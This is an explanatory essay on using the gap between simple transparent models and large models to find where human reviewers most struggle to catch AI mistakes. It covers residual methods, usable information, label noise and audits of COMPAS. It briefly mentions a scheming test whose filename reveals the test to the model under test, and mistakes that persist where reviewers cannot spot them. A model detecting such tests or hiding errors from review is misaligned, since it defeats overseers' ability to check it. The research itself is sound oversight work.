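# Using gaps between simple transparent models and large models to locate where oversight is hardest

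## The proposal and what it assumes

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people watch what the system produces and step in when an output is wrong or dangerous. Reviewers can examine only a fraction of that output closely, so whoever organises the oversight has to choose where to send them, and would like to know which kinds of case they judge least reliably. One proposal for finding out is to compare two models, which are programs that have learned from past cases to give answers about new ones. One model is simple enough for a person to follow completely, and the other is far larger and more accurate. The proposal assumes that when the simple model fails on an input and the large one succeeds, the large model is using something that people do not understand. If so, people would also have the most trouble noticing the large model's mistakes on inputs of this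 kind.

### More output than people can review

The shortage of reviewers is easiest to see in software, because code review leaves records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of its newly merged code in May 2026. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

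Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted code reviews in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. Most changes were still reviewed: about 80 per cent of those with no detectable AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with it. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the share reviewed fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, though only to around 40 per cent in repositories that stayed active throughout. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. Compared with the rate for all changes in early 2024, the rate in June 2026 was 36 per cent as high for AI-assisted changes and 46 per cent as high for other changes. Comments per line are a crude measure of attention, and Bodkin and colleagues treat the drop as only suggestive.

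Reviewers can also look at an output and miss what is wrong with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They missed silent defects yet felt confident, because they had run generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the defects. According to Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. The first two vary from one kind of case to another. Which cases reviewers should take first is still an open question in the literature surveyed in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026). Comparing the two models is one possible way to choose those cases, and it needs no reviewers until the end.

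### The two models

A *transparent model* is small and plain enough that a person can follow how it reaches every prediction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that fits in four lines. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of leaving jail or prison:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest;
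- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, but anyone can apply them by hand and give the exact reason for each prediction.

A *large model* is a more accurate model with too many parts for a person to follow in full. The *Kimi K3* model card, which Moonshot AI published with its language model in 2026, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone reading one parameter a second would need almost 90,000 years to finish and would still understand very little. Much smaller models also count as large in this sense. For example, no one can keep track of a few thousand decision trees voting together.

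### The procedure

A team starts with a task for which it has recorded answers. It trains a simple transparent model and a large model on one part of the records, then scores both on the rest, the held-out cases, because the large model could get the training cases right by memorising their answers. The team then collects the *gap cases*, the individual inputs that the transparent model gets wrong and the large model gets right.

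A list of past gap cases is of little use to a supervisor, who has to handle new inputs without yet knowing the right answers. So the last step is to look for *gap regions*, describable groups of inputs in which gap cases are common. Existing methods do something close to this. *Controversy Rules* (2018) presents a method for finding regions where two classifiers disagree unusually often, and *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compares the predictions of two neural networks to find which features of a gamble are associated with large differences in prediction. Both look at disagreement regardless of which model is right, so a search for gap regions must also use the recorded answers.

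The description also has to make sense to the people who will use it. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), which divides inputs into regions for a different purpose, calls it essential that the regions match categories people understand. A bank could act on a region like "loan applicants under 25 with two jobs", but not on a cluster that exists only in the large model's internal numbers, however many gap cases it contains.

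### One thousand cases

Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question and the team has 1,000 held-out cases. The numbers below are invented.

| Transparent model | Large model | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 770 |
| wrong | right | 130 (the gap cases) |
| right | wrong | 30 |
| wrong | wrong | 70 |

The transparent model is right on 800 cases and the large model on 900. The large model's ten-point lead is the 130 gap cases, which only it gets right, minus the 30 cases that only the transparent model gets right. Those 30 are not surprising. *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (2019) points out that a complex model can perform best overall without being the best everywhere.

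The large model is right in every gap case (the second row), so these cases contain no mistakes for reviewers to catch. All 100 of its mistakes are in the last two rows. If a supervisor sent reviewers only the 130 gap cases, they could do no better than approve everything, and any objection would be a false alarm. The proposal therefore has to be about the large model's occasional mistakes on other inputs in the same gap region, rather than about individual gap cases.

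Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases form a gap region. It holds 80 of the gap cases, 90 cases that both models get right, 10 that only the transparent model gets right and 20 that both get wrong. The large model therefore makes 30 mistakes in the region and 70 among the other 800 cases. If reviewers check every case and catch 70 per cent of the mistakes outside the region but only 40 per cent inside it, they miss 21 mistakes outside and 18 inside, so nearly half of the missed mistakes are in a fifth of the cases.

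The claim is about the reviewers, specifically the difference between the 40 and the 70. The large model also errs more often inside the region (15 per cent of the time, against just under 9 per cent outside). That would be a good reason to send reviewers there even if they were equally good at catching errors everywhere, but it is a separate point about the model. The table contains neither the 40 nor the 70, and further work on the two models would not produce them. Getting from the table to those numbers takes three assumptions.

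### Assumption 1: the gap reflects real structure and not noise

The large model has to be succeeding because it has picked up a genuine pattern, one that will still be there in new cases.

There is good evidence for this in psychology. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a large model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments. For one study of decision-making, the researchers had another language model propose an explanation of the participants' choices, which they turned into a simple formal model. They then looked at the responses that Centaur predicted accurately and the simple model did not, which are in effect gap cases, and used them to design a better simple model. The new model was as predictive as Centaur and still interpretable, which would be unlikely if the gaps were only noise. But the result fits less well with the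 rest of the proposal, because people could write down the missing pattern once they knew where to look.

Gap cases are open to doubt because the recorded answers partly reflect errors and luck. If an outcome is effectively a coin toss and the two models give different answers, the large model will be scored as right half the time, which creates a gap case by chance. The expected number of such cases depends on how noisy the records are and how often the models disagree. The danger is greatest where the real gap is small, as it often is. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand in which simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the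 algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and cleaning and reinterpreting the data helped more than changing the algorithm. With a gap that small, a team could easily spend its time describing regions where the large model did better only by chance.

### Assumption 2: people fail where the transparent model fails

The proposal uses the transparent model as a stand-in for a human mind. The argument for this is that people, too, can weigh only a few considerations at once. Rudin uses the old estimate of seven, give or take two, to argue that models with few terms are easier to understand. The resemblance is closer in some professions. Physicians have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand that assign points for a patient's symptoms, and a reviewer who uses such a score will misjudge much the same patients as a transparent model of the same form.

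People can do many things that they cannot put into rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and EBSCO's reference entry gives his example of picking out a loved one's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. No short list of rules about facial features comes close to matching this ability. Comparing a simple model with a large one on photographs would therefore reveal an enormous gap region where human reviewers need no help. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about recognizing a bus in a picture. People do this easily, even though it is hard to specify what makes the answer correct.

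Faces raise a second difficulty, which is deciding whose failures the transparent model is supposed to predict. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which participants matched photographs of faces to poor-quality security-camera images. Participants who knew the people in the images were right about 90 per cent of the time, and those who did not were significantly less accurate with the same pictures. A gap region depends only on the inputs and the two models, so it would be the same for both groups, and the warning it gives could be right for one group and wrong for the other. The same is presumably true for a specialist and a trainee looking at the same scan.

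The assumption can also fail in the opposite direction, when people miss things in places where the gap doesn't indicate difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make "alien mistakes", which are unlike any a human colleague would make. In their example, an agent builds a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model being tested. The name is quick to fix, but a reviewer might never think to check it.

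### Assumption 3: cases that are hard to solve are also hard to check

*Solving* a case means producing the answer, while *checking* means judging whether a given answer is right. The transparent model's failures and most of the human failures in assumption 2 are failures to solve, but an overseer's job is to check.

The distinction between checking and solving hardly matters for the 1,000 cases above. Anyone who can tell that "yes" is wrong has solved the case, since only "no" is left. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the general argument that someone who can check but not solve could still find the answer by running through all the candidates. That is impractical with billions of candidates but takes a single step with two. So assumption 3 is true almost by definition when the answer is a bare yes or no. The distinction also matters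 little for some richer tasks. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that for some tasks, checking an answer takes almost as much effort as finding one.

A problem that is hard to solve can be easy to check if the answer comes with something to inspect. If the question is whether 8,051 is prime, a plain "no" leaves the checker with the whole problem, but "no, it is 83 times 97" takes one multiplication to confirm. For a number hundreds of digits long, finding a factor can take an enormous amount of work, but checking it still takes one multiplication. A completed Sudoku is also much easier to check than to solve. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this with the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, since people often recognise a name they could not have come up with. In domains like these, a gap region could be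 full of cases that any reviewer could check, even if none could solve them.

It is less clear how far this optimism extends to harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three language models check their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly, which the paper takes as a sign that checking is easier. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a checker that approved every step without reading would agree with the human annotators on exactly the steps that were written correctly, making the two shares equal. Beating that baseline shows some ability to check, but it doesn't show how many of the wrong steps the models caught. The checkers were also models, not people.

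Checking an answer can even be harder than finding one. *Answer Matching* compares a question with many right answers to a large dartboard, which is easy to hit although its exact edge may be hard to draw. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a model on human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. How hard a mistake is to spot would then depend on which mistakes training had already removed, and only loosely on how hard the case was to solve. Such mistakes could occur anywhere, including in cases a four-line rule list gets right.

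### Where evidence on the assumptions comes from

The proposal needs all three assumptions to hold for the same inputs, but the evidence on them comes from separate lines of research. Evidence on the first includes the mathematics of noise and disagreement, audits that compare a transparent model with an opaque one (a model whose workings the auditor cannot see), and studies of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. For the second, researchers can use records of professionals' decisions, including a study of heart-attack testing, and comparisons of which cases are difficult for people and for models. The third has been tested in experiments where people, or weaker models in their place, judge model answers, some of which are wrong. Researchers designed most of this work for other purposes. Auditors, for instance, wanted to know what was inside a secret score, and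 engineers working on distillation wanted models that were cheaper to run.

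## What the gap between two models measures

Nobody can tell from a single gap case whether the large model found a real pattern or was right by chance on a noisy record. Averaging over many cases partly separates the two possibilities.

### Residuals against the data and against a large model

People who build simple models usually improve them by studying *residuals*, the differences between the model's predictions and the recorded outcomes. A big residual suggests that the model is missing something. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) propose that, once there is enough data to train a good large model, researchers compare the simple model's predictions with the large model's instead of with the recorded outcomes. They call the ordinary residuals raw and the new ones smoothed.

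Let f be the true pattern, meaning the outcome to expect on average for a given input. The recorded outcome y is f plus noise, which averages zero, has variance σ² and is unrelated to the input. Let g be the transparent model's prediction and h the large model's. The raw residual has two parts:

y − g = (f − g) + noise

Squaring both sides and averaging over all cases gives

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

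because the cross term, twice the noise times (f − g), averages to zero. The first term on the right is the transparent model's true shortfall, which is what the model-builder wants to find. The second is the noise variance, and no improvement to g will remove it.

The smoothed residual splits in a similar way:

h − g = (f − g) + (h − f)

average of (h − g)² = average of (f − g)² + average of (h − f)² + 2 × average of (f − g)(h − f)

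The large model's squared error and a covariance term replace the noise. The covariance may not be zero, because the two models may make errors on the same inputs. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the smoothed residual is the better guide when these two terms add up to less than σ².

Suppose the shortfall is 0.04, the noise variance is 0.10, the large model's squared error is 0.01 and the covariance is zero. The average squared raw residual is then 0.14, and the shortfall makes up 29 per cent of it. The average squared smoothed residual is 0.05, and the shortfall makes up 80 per cent of it.

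The noise most distorts the top of the list, where researchers look. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of a million is almost 5 above. So the more distinct inputs a dataset has, the more its largest raw residuals reflect extreme noise.

The condition is easier to meet when the models share mistakes. If the large model tends to err in the same direction as the transparent one, the covariance is negative, which shrinks the smoothed residual. A large model that reproduced the transparent model's predictions exactly would meet the condition with a residual of zero everywhere, and comparing the two would reveal nothing.

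The condition is also hard to verify because no one observes f. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it holds once the large model predicts better than the simple one. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it compares the large model's error with the simple model's shortfall rather than with the noise. If the shortfall is 0.04, the large model's error is 0.03 and the noise is 0.01, the large model predicts better, but the raw residuals are still the better guide because they are 80 per cent signal, compared with 57 per cent for the gap between the models. The method is therefore most useful where the records are noisy.

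### The Moral Machine study

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should kill when it cannot spare everyone. Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 responses to dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their transparent model was a "choice model" with 22 parameters. It gives each of 20 kinds of character (a girl, a female doctor, a dog and so on) a fixed value and adds up the values in each group. It then subtracts a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve, and another if the group is crossing illegally. The higher a group's total, the more likely people are to save it. The large model was a neural network with over 3,000 parameters. On held-out dilemmas, the choice model predicted 75.6 per cent of responses and the network 76.8 per cent.

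These five dilemmas have the largest raw residuals among those that at least 100 people answered. Each percentage is the share of people who chose to kill the group on the left, or the share that a model predicted would.

| People | Recorded | Choice model | Network | Raw residual (points) | Smoothed residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 649 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% | 87.9 | 5.3 |
| 924 | 5.1% | 59.1% | 25.8% | 54.0 | 33.3 |
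| 2,671 | 29.2% | 76.0% | 34.6% | 46.8 | 41.4 |
| 146 | 27.4% | 73.6% | 34.9% | 46.2 | 38.7 |
| 2,589 | 28.7% | 74.1% | 33.8% | 45.4 | 40.3 |

In the first row, nearly everyone apparently chose to run over a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive to spare a dog and three cats. Agrawal and colleagues looked up 44 very similar dilemmas, in which only 11 to 26 per cent of people made that choice. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because a sample of 649 would rarely stray more than about three points from the true share. A recording fault or a batch of unserious answers seems more likely. Twelve similar dilemmas suggest that the second row is right in direction but exaggerated in size. The other three rows look like real shortcomings of the choice model, since the network's predictions are close to the records. The raw list in this first round was therefore not all noise, but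 its top entry would have misled a researcher.

The two lists differed more in later rounds, as the algebra would suggest. Improving the choice model reduces the shortfall but not the noise. In the earlier example, cutting the shortfall from 0.04 to 0.01 would lower the signal's share of the raw residual from 29 to 9 per cent, but half of the smoothed residual would still be signal.

The largest smoothed residuals all came from dilemmas in which a human was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. Most people would swerve and hit the animal. The choice model often predicted the opposite, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. So Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that humans come before animals whatever the circumstances. Further down the list of residuals, they noticed a preference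 for the young over the old. Both contrasts were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues also added the other four, which were sex, fitness, social status and group size. Later rounds added finer contrasts and combinations of them. After four rounds the choice model matched the network's 76.8 per cent, and a person could still read every feature and its weight.

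A pattern found by searching through data can be an accident of that data, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of theirs on about 2,000 new participants, with predictions registered in advance:

- People are less willing to save a criminal than another human when the alternative is a dog. The difference was between 11 and 28 per cent and was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.
- People go easier on children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three of the four differences predicted here appeared, and seven of eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none.
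- When there is no crossing signal and the car is heading for the person whom people value less (a man rather than a woman, say), they judge almost as if that person were crossing illegally. They are more lenient when the car is heading for the other person. All eight predictions held.

This is good evidence for assumption 1, at least in one domain with an enormous dataset. Nobody in the study had to judge whether any of the network's predictions were right, so the study doesn't test the assumptions about people's failures and about checking.

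### What disagreement reveals

A team can compute smoothed residuals for inputs that have no recorded answer yet, since the calculation uses only the two models' predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the smoothed residual shows only whether the models disagree. The team would then want to know how often the large model is right when the two models differ.

Let a be the large model's error rate, b the transparent model's error rate and d the share of cases on which they disagree. Call the share of cases that only the large model gets right p, and the share that only the transparent model gets right q. With two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one of them is right, so p + q = d. Cases that both get wrong add equally to both error rates and cancel in the difference, so p − q = b − a. Adding the two equations gives 2p = d + b − a. The large model is therefore right in this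 share of the disagreements:

p / d = (d + b − a) / 2d

In the 1,000-case example, a is 0.10, b is 0.20 and d is 0.16, which gives 0.26 / 0.32, or 81 per cent. If there are more than two possible answers, the models can disagree and both be wrong, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

The same algebra gives the share of cases that both models get wrong, (a + b − d) / 2. Here that is 7 per cent, so 70 of the large model's 100 mistakes are in cases where the transparent model gives the same wrong answer. A supervisor who sent reviewers only the disagreements could catch 30 mistakes at most. The large model is still wrong more often when the models disagree (19 per cent of cases) than when they agree (8 per cent), so it makes sense for reviewers to start with the disagreements, but they should also read cases where the models agree.

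How bad this is depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. The next table keeps the error rates at 10 and 20 per cent and varies only the disagreement rate.

| Disagreement rate | Large model right when they disagree | Large model's mistakes (of 100) hidden in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the minimum) | 100% | 100 |
| 16% (the example) | 81% | 70 |
| 26% (independent mistakes) | 69% | 20 |
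| 30% (the maximum) | 67% | 0 |

The less the models disagree, the safer it is to side with the large model when they do, and the less the comparison reveals about where the large model fails. At the minimum, every disagreement is a gap case and contains no mistake by the large model at all. (Disagreement also matters in a theorem about students that improve on weak teachers, which belongs with the experiments on weaker models.)

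A team can measure the disagreement rate on unlabelled inputs, but it needs recorded answers to measure the two error rates. To calculate the figure for one region, it needs the error rates for that region. If it puts the overall rates into the formula instead, the result could be badly wrong in the unusual regions it is looking for.

### Measuring the gap in bits

Counting right and wrong answers ignores how sure each model was. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a finer measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It addresses a problem with Shannon's standard definition of information, under which an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text. This is true for someone with unlimited computing power, but the definition is useless to anyone else. They therefore define *usable information* relative to a family of models, such as all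 linear scores or all versions of a particular neural network. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the measure, describes it as relative to the observer.

The definition of usable information uses surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A probability of 1 means no surprise, a half means 1 bit and a quarter means 2 bits. Usable information is the difference between two averages. The first is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family achieves without seeing the input, when it can only go by how common each answer is. The second is the lowest that any model in the family achieves when it does see the input. Usable information is the first minus the second. If the family contains every possible model, the result is Shannon's measure. For a family of linear models with a fixed spread around each prediction, it is the variance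 that the best line explains, as in ordinary regression.

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply the idea to single cases by subtracting the surprise with the input from the surprise without it, with no averaging. Suppose the right answer is "yes", half of all answers are "yes", and the transparent model gives "yes" a probability of 0.25 while the large model gives it 0.90. Without the input, the surprise is 1 bit for both models. With the input, the transparent model's surprise is 2 bits, so it gets 1 − 2 = −1 bit from this case and would have done better without the input. The large model's surprise is 0.15 bits, so it gets 0.85. The gap is 1.85 bits, which is also log₂(0.90 / 0.25), since the no-input term cancels.

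Measuring the gap in bits picks up differences that a count of gap cases would miss. If the two models give the right answer probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, both are correct, but the gap is still 0.8 bits. The measure can also mislead. With probabilities of 0.01 and 0.51, the gap is 5.7 bits, although the large model is barely better than a coin toss. Most of that gap comes from the transparent model's overconfidence, so a list ranked by bits may need checking before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about the large model's ability.

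Averaging the gap over a group of inputs gives a score for a candidate gap region. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this for one model at a time, but their results suggest how a comparison between two models might work. In a dataset of online posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the text held 0.724 bits of information usable by BERT, a language model from 2018. When they deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.490 bits remained. A word list could therefore capture roughly two-thirds of the information BERT could use. The remaining third would be the gap to investigate, and presumably comes partly from posts that are hateful without using any of the 50 words.

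### What distorts the gap

Errors in the recorded answers, or *label noise*, can affect any of these measures. If the answer in the 1.85-bit example were wrongly recorded as "no", the same two predictions would produce a gap of −2.9 bits, which would appear to favour the transparent model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest using very low scores to find mislabelled cases. One of the ten lowest-scoring sentences in a grammar test was "Cynthia chewed.", which the dataset lists as ungrammatical but they consider possibly grammatical.

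Random errors in the recorded answers have a fairly small effect on the count of gap cases, because they cannot change whether the models disagree. If 10 per cent of the answers in the 1,000-case example were flipped at random, the 130 gap cases would become 120 on average, and only 3 of those would be false. Searching for gap regions is riskier, because some groups of cases will look like gap regions by chance. If the models are equally good in some part of the data, five disagreements there will all favour the large model about once in 32 tries, so someone who examines 100 such groups will find about three that look like gap regions. The usual safeguard is to find regions in one part of the records and confirm them in another.

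Systematic errors are worse, because a large model can learn them. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and about 6 per cent in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. On the mislabelled images, higher-capacity models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. In some recorded gap cases, therefore, the transparent model may be right and the large model may be repeating the annotators' mistake. A reviewer who rejected the large model's answer in such a case would be correct, but the records would count the rejection as a false alarm. The effect was too small to change model rankings on the existing benchmarks, but Northcutt and colleagues calculate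 that a modest rise in the share of wrong labels would reverse some of them.

Luck in training can create gap cases even when every label is right. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared two sizes of BERT on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The larger model was right where the smaller was wrong on 7 per cent of cases, and the reverse was true on 4.5 per cent. But 8 per cent of answers also differed between two copies of the smaller model trained with different random seeds only in the last stage. The two copies had almost identical accuracy, so up to 4 per cent of inputs can be gap cases between copies of the same model.

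To average out the luck of individual training runs, Zhong and colleagues trained 50 models of each size and scored every case by how many of the 50 got it right. Even after this averaging, the largest models did better than the smallest on at least 21 per cent of cases and worse on at least 4 to 6 per cent, depending on how strict the statistics were. Training a model with trillions of parameters 50 times would be infeasible, but most of the variation came from the final stage of training, which takes less compute, so repeating only that stage would help. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and even the smallest is a neural network that no one could follow step by step.

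They also examined by hand some of the cases that the largest model nearly always got wrong and the smallest nearly always got right. Wrong or debatable labels were more common there than elsewhere, but most labels were fine, and they found no pattern in the correctly labelled cases. These cases are the reverse of gap cases. Still, the result suggests that two models can differ in a real and repeatable way without anyone being able to describe the difference to a reviewer.

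The gap also depends on which transparent model the team happens to choose. Agrawal and colleagues fitted several to the same Moral Machine data:

| Transparent model | Accuracy | Gap to the network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% | 13.8 |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% | 4.9 |
| Both (the choice model) | 75.6% | 1.2 |
| Choice model after four rounds | 76.8% | 0.0 |

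The network and the people who might have to check its predictions are the same in every row. If the size of the gap showed how hard their job was, the job would have gone from hard to trivial because researchers edited a formula. A defender of the proposal could answer that the transparent model should represent what reviewers know, which would rule out the first two rows. That seems right, but someone would then have to find out what the reviewers know before choosing the model, and an off-the-shelf rule list or linear score would not be enough.

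Finally, a large language model's training text may have contained the test questions and their answers. Holding cases back, as the basic procedure does, does not prevent this if the model's developer had already collected them from the internet. If the large model in the 1,000-case example had memorised a random tenth of the answers, 7 of the 70 cases that both models got wrong would become gap cases. If it had memorised every answer, all 200 of the transparent model's failures would be gap cases, and the gap would show only where the transparent model fails. One remedy is to test on data that could not have been in the training text, such as answers generated from a newly invented formula.

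### Language models that explain residuals

Someone still has to look at a list of residuals and work out what the cases have in common. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) calls this usual technique the "method of staring". The paper uses a language model to do this work instead, with Centaur, the large model of human choices discussed earlier, for comparison. A ready-made large model helps because many psychology datasets are too small to train one. For example, the choice experiment in which *Centaur* (2024) made this kind of comparison had fewer than 100 participants.

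The automated version uses the same kind of experiment, in which participants judge which of two products is better from the ratings of four experts of known reliability. It starts with a simple model written in a few lines of code. Each round, it collects the choices to which Centaur gave a noticeably higher probability than the simple model did, and a language model rewrites the code to account for them. Lower scores mean a better fit for the number of parameters. After five rounds, the average score was 80.7 and the best was 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Several of the resulting models used the easy-to-understand strategy of giving extra weight to the most reliable expert.

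People can add each pattern found this way to the transparent model, which closes part of the gap. The cases that remain are better candidates for what people do not understand, but no one has explained them. They could still be useful for oversight if people can describe where they occur, even without knowing what the large model is doing there.

A formula may also close the gap for the wrong reason. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, warn that models of behaviour written by language models can fit well by invalid means, such as using the outcome of a choice to predict that choice. Their system, which does not work from residuals, changes the later data and rejects any model whose earlier predictions change as a result. When they removed these checks, the models tended to use such invalid means,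 and their parameters were less consistently related to independent psychological measures.

*From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026) tests the explanations more severely. Its system gives a language model the cases that a base model predicts worst. The language model proposes what the base model is missing, writes a correction formula and revises it over up to ten rounds. The system uses raw residuals, measured against the records rather than against a large model, so the noise term in the first decomposition applies in full. In one task, predicting how much protein a chemical mixture yields, a linear model explained 41 per cent of the variance. A correction based on the interaction of two ingredients raised that to 65 per cent.

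The language model might have been recalling biochemistry, so Rezaei and Krishnan generated data from an invented formula. All eight corrections that the system kept contained both hidden nonlinear terms and left out the irrelevant variable, though the test used only two random seeds. When they shuffled the protein yields to remove any real pattern, the corrections did not reliably improve the predictions. The verbal explanations were less trustworthy than the formulas. When they swapped the ingredients' names, the system still improved the predictions a little, but in three of five runs it gave a fluent biochemical account that was wrong about which ingredients were involved. Two human raters without specialist training flagged 80 of 100 such accounts as inconsistent with the true ingredients.

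Rezaei and Krishnan also took formulas that had helped on one batch of protein experiments and applied them unchanged to eight others. In the four batches that used the same recipe, the formulas improved the predictions 95 per cent of the time. In the four that used different ranges of ingredients, they did so less than 3 per cent of the time, and on average they made the predictions worse. Assumption 1 requires a pattern that holds in new cases, and these patterns held only when the recipe stayed the same. A gap region found in one hospital's scans could likewise be absent from another's.

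## Audits that compare a transparent model with an opaque one

Auditors of commercial models often cannot run the model on any case they like, as was possible with the network in the Moral Machine study. Courts, police forces and lenders use risk scores from models that their owners keep secret, so an outsider may have only a list of past cases with their scores and outcomes. There are several ways to compare a transparent model with an opaque one, and some of them need only these records.

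### Distill-and-Compare

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed an audit for this situation. The auditor trains two transparent models on the same cases and features. One, the mimic model, learns to predict the opaque model's scores (a form of distillation), and the other, the outcome model, learns to predict what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted. The two models would be similar if the scores reflected the real risks, so a difference between them suggests that the scores diverge from the outcomes.

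Both models have an additive form. Each feature has its own curve, which gives the amount that a value of that feature adds to the prediction or takes away from it:

prediction = constant + h₁(age) + h₂(prior offences) + h₃(sex) + …

Some versions also include terms for pairs of features. Because the outcome model and the mimic model share the same form, an auditor can compare them by subtracting the outcome model's age curve from the mimic model's and reading off the difference at every age. There is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

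The two sets of curves first have to be on the same scale. Tan and colleagues use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Some scores already rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome, but a Chicago Police score that runs from 0 to 500 did not. Below 350, a higher score meant hardly any extra risk, and above that the risk climbed steeply. In such cases the auditor fits a curve that never falls and uses it to convert the scores before training the mimic model. Otherwise the bend in the scale would look like a difference in how the two models assess people. But the conversion would also hide a real mistake in the scale, such as a score that overstated the risk of everyone in the middle of the range.

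The next step is to check that a difference is larger than chance would produce. Tan and colleagues train both models many times on different splits of the data and calculate

variance of the difference = variance of mimic curve + variance of outcome curve − 2 × covariance

Because both models use the same cases each time, an unusual sample tends to shift both curves in the same direction. That makes the covariance positive and the estimated difference more precise. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average difference. It applies to one point on a curve, such as age 50, so scanning a whole curve gives more chances of finding a spurious difference.

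Finally, the auditor tests for missing features. Suppose the opaque model uses answers to a questionnaire that the auditor has never seen, and those answers help predict arrests. For a person whose answers indicate high risk, the mimic model will underestimate the score and the outcome model will underestimate the risk. The sizes of the two models' errors will therefore tend to correlate. A correlation near zero suggests that nothing important is missing. A positive correlation is harder to interpret, because an interaction between known features that neither model can represent would have the same effect. The test doesn't require transparent models, so an auditor can repeat it with more flexible ones to tell the two explanations apart.

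### Audits with a known answer

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on models whose workings were at least partly public. One was a score for the chance that someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. They scored 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic model on the scores, with 40 features available to it. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of zero. This shows that the procedure works, but the test was easy because the score is itself additive and contains no noise.

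The Chicago score was a better test. It estimates the chance that a person will be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The published data have 16 features, and the police say the score uses eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16, and its curves for the eight unused features were flat. The outcome model's curves for those features were not flat, so the features contain information about shootings that the score leaves out.

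Race and sex are among the eight, and the police particularly stress that they do not use these two. A difference between a model and the outcomes can therefore come from a deliberate decision rather than from what people understand.

### COMPAS

COMPAS is a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores and outcomes from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Tan and colleagues used fewer than 7,000 of these cases.

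| Group | COMPAS scores compared with recorded outcomes |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Close agreement over most of the range |
| Aged 20 to 70 | Close agreement |
| Aged 18 or 19 | Low risk in the scores, apparently the highest risk in the outcomes |
| Over 70 | The two differ, but the outcome curve is very uncertain |
| African Americans | Higher risk in the scores than in the outcomes |
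| Caucasians | Lower risk in the scores than in the outcomes |
| Women | Higher risk in the scores than in the outcomes |
| Men | Lower risk in the scores than in the outcomes |

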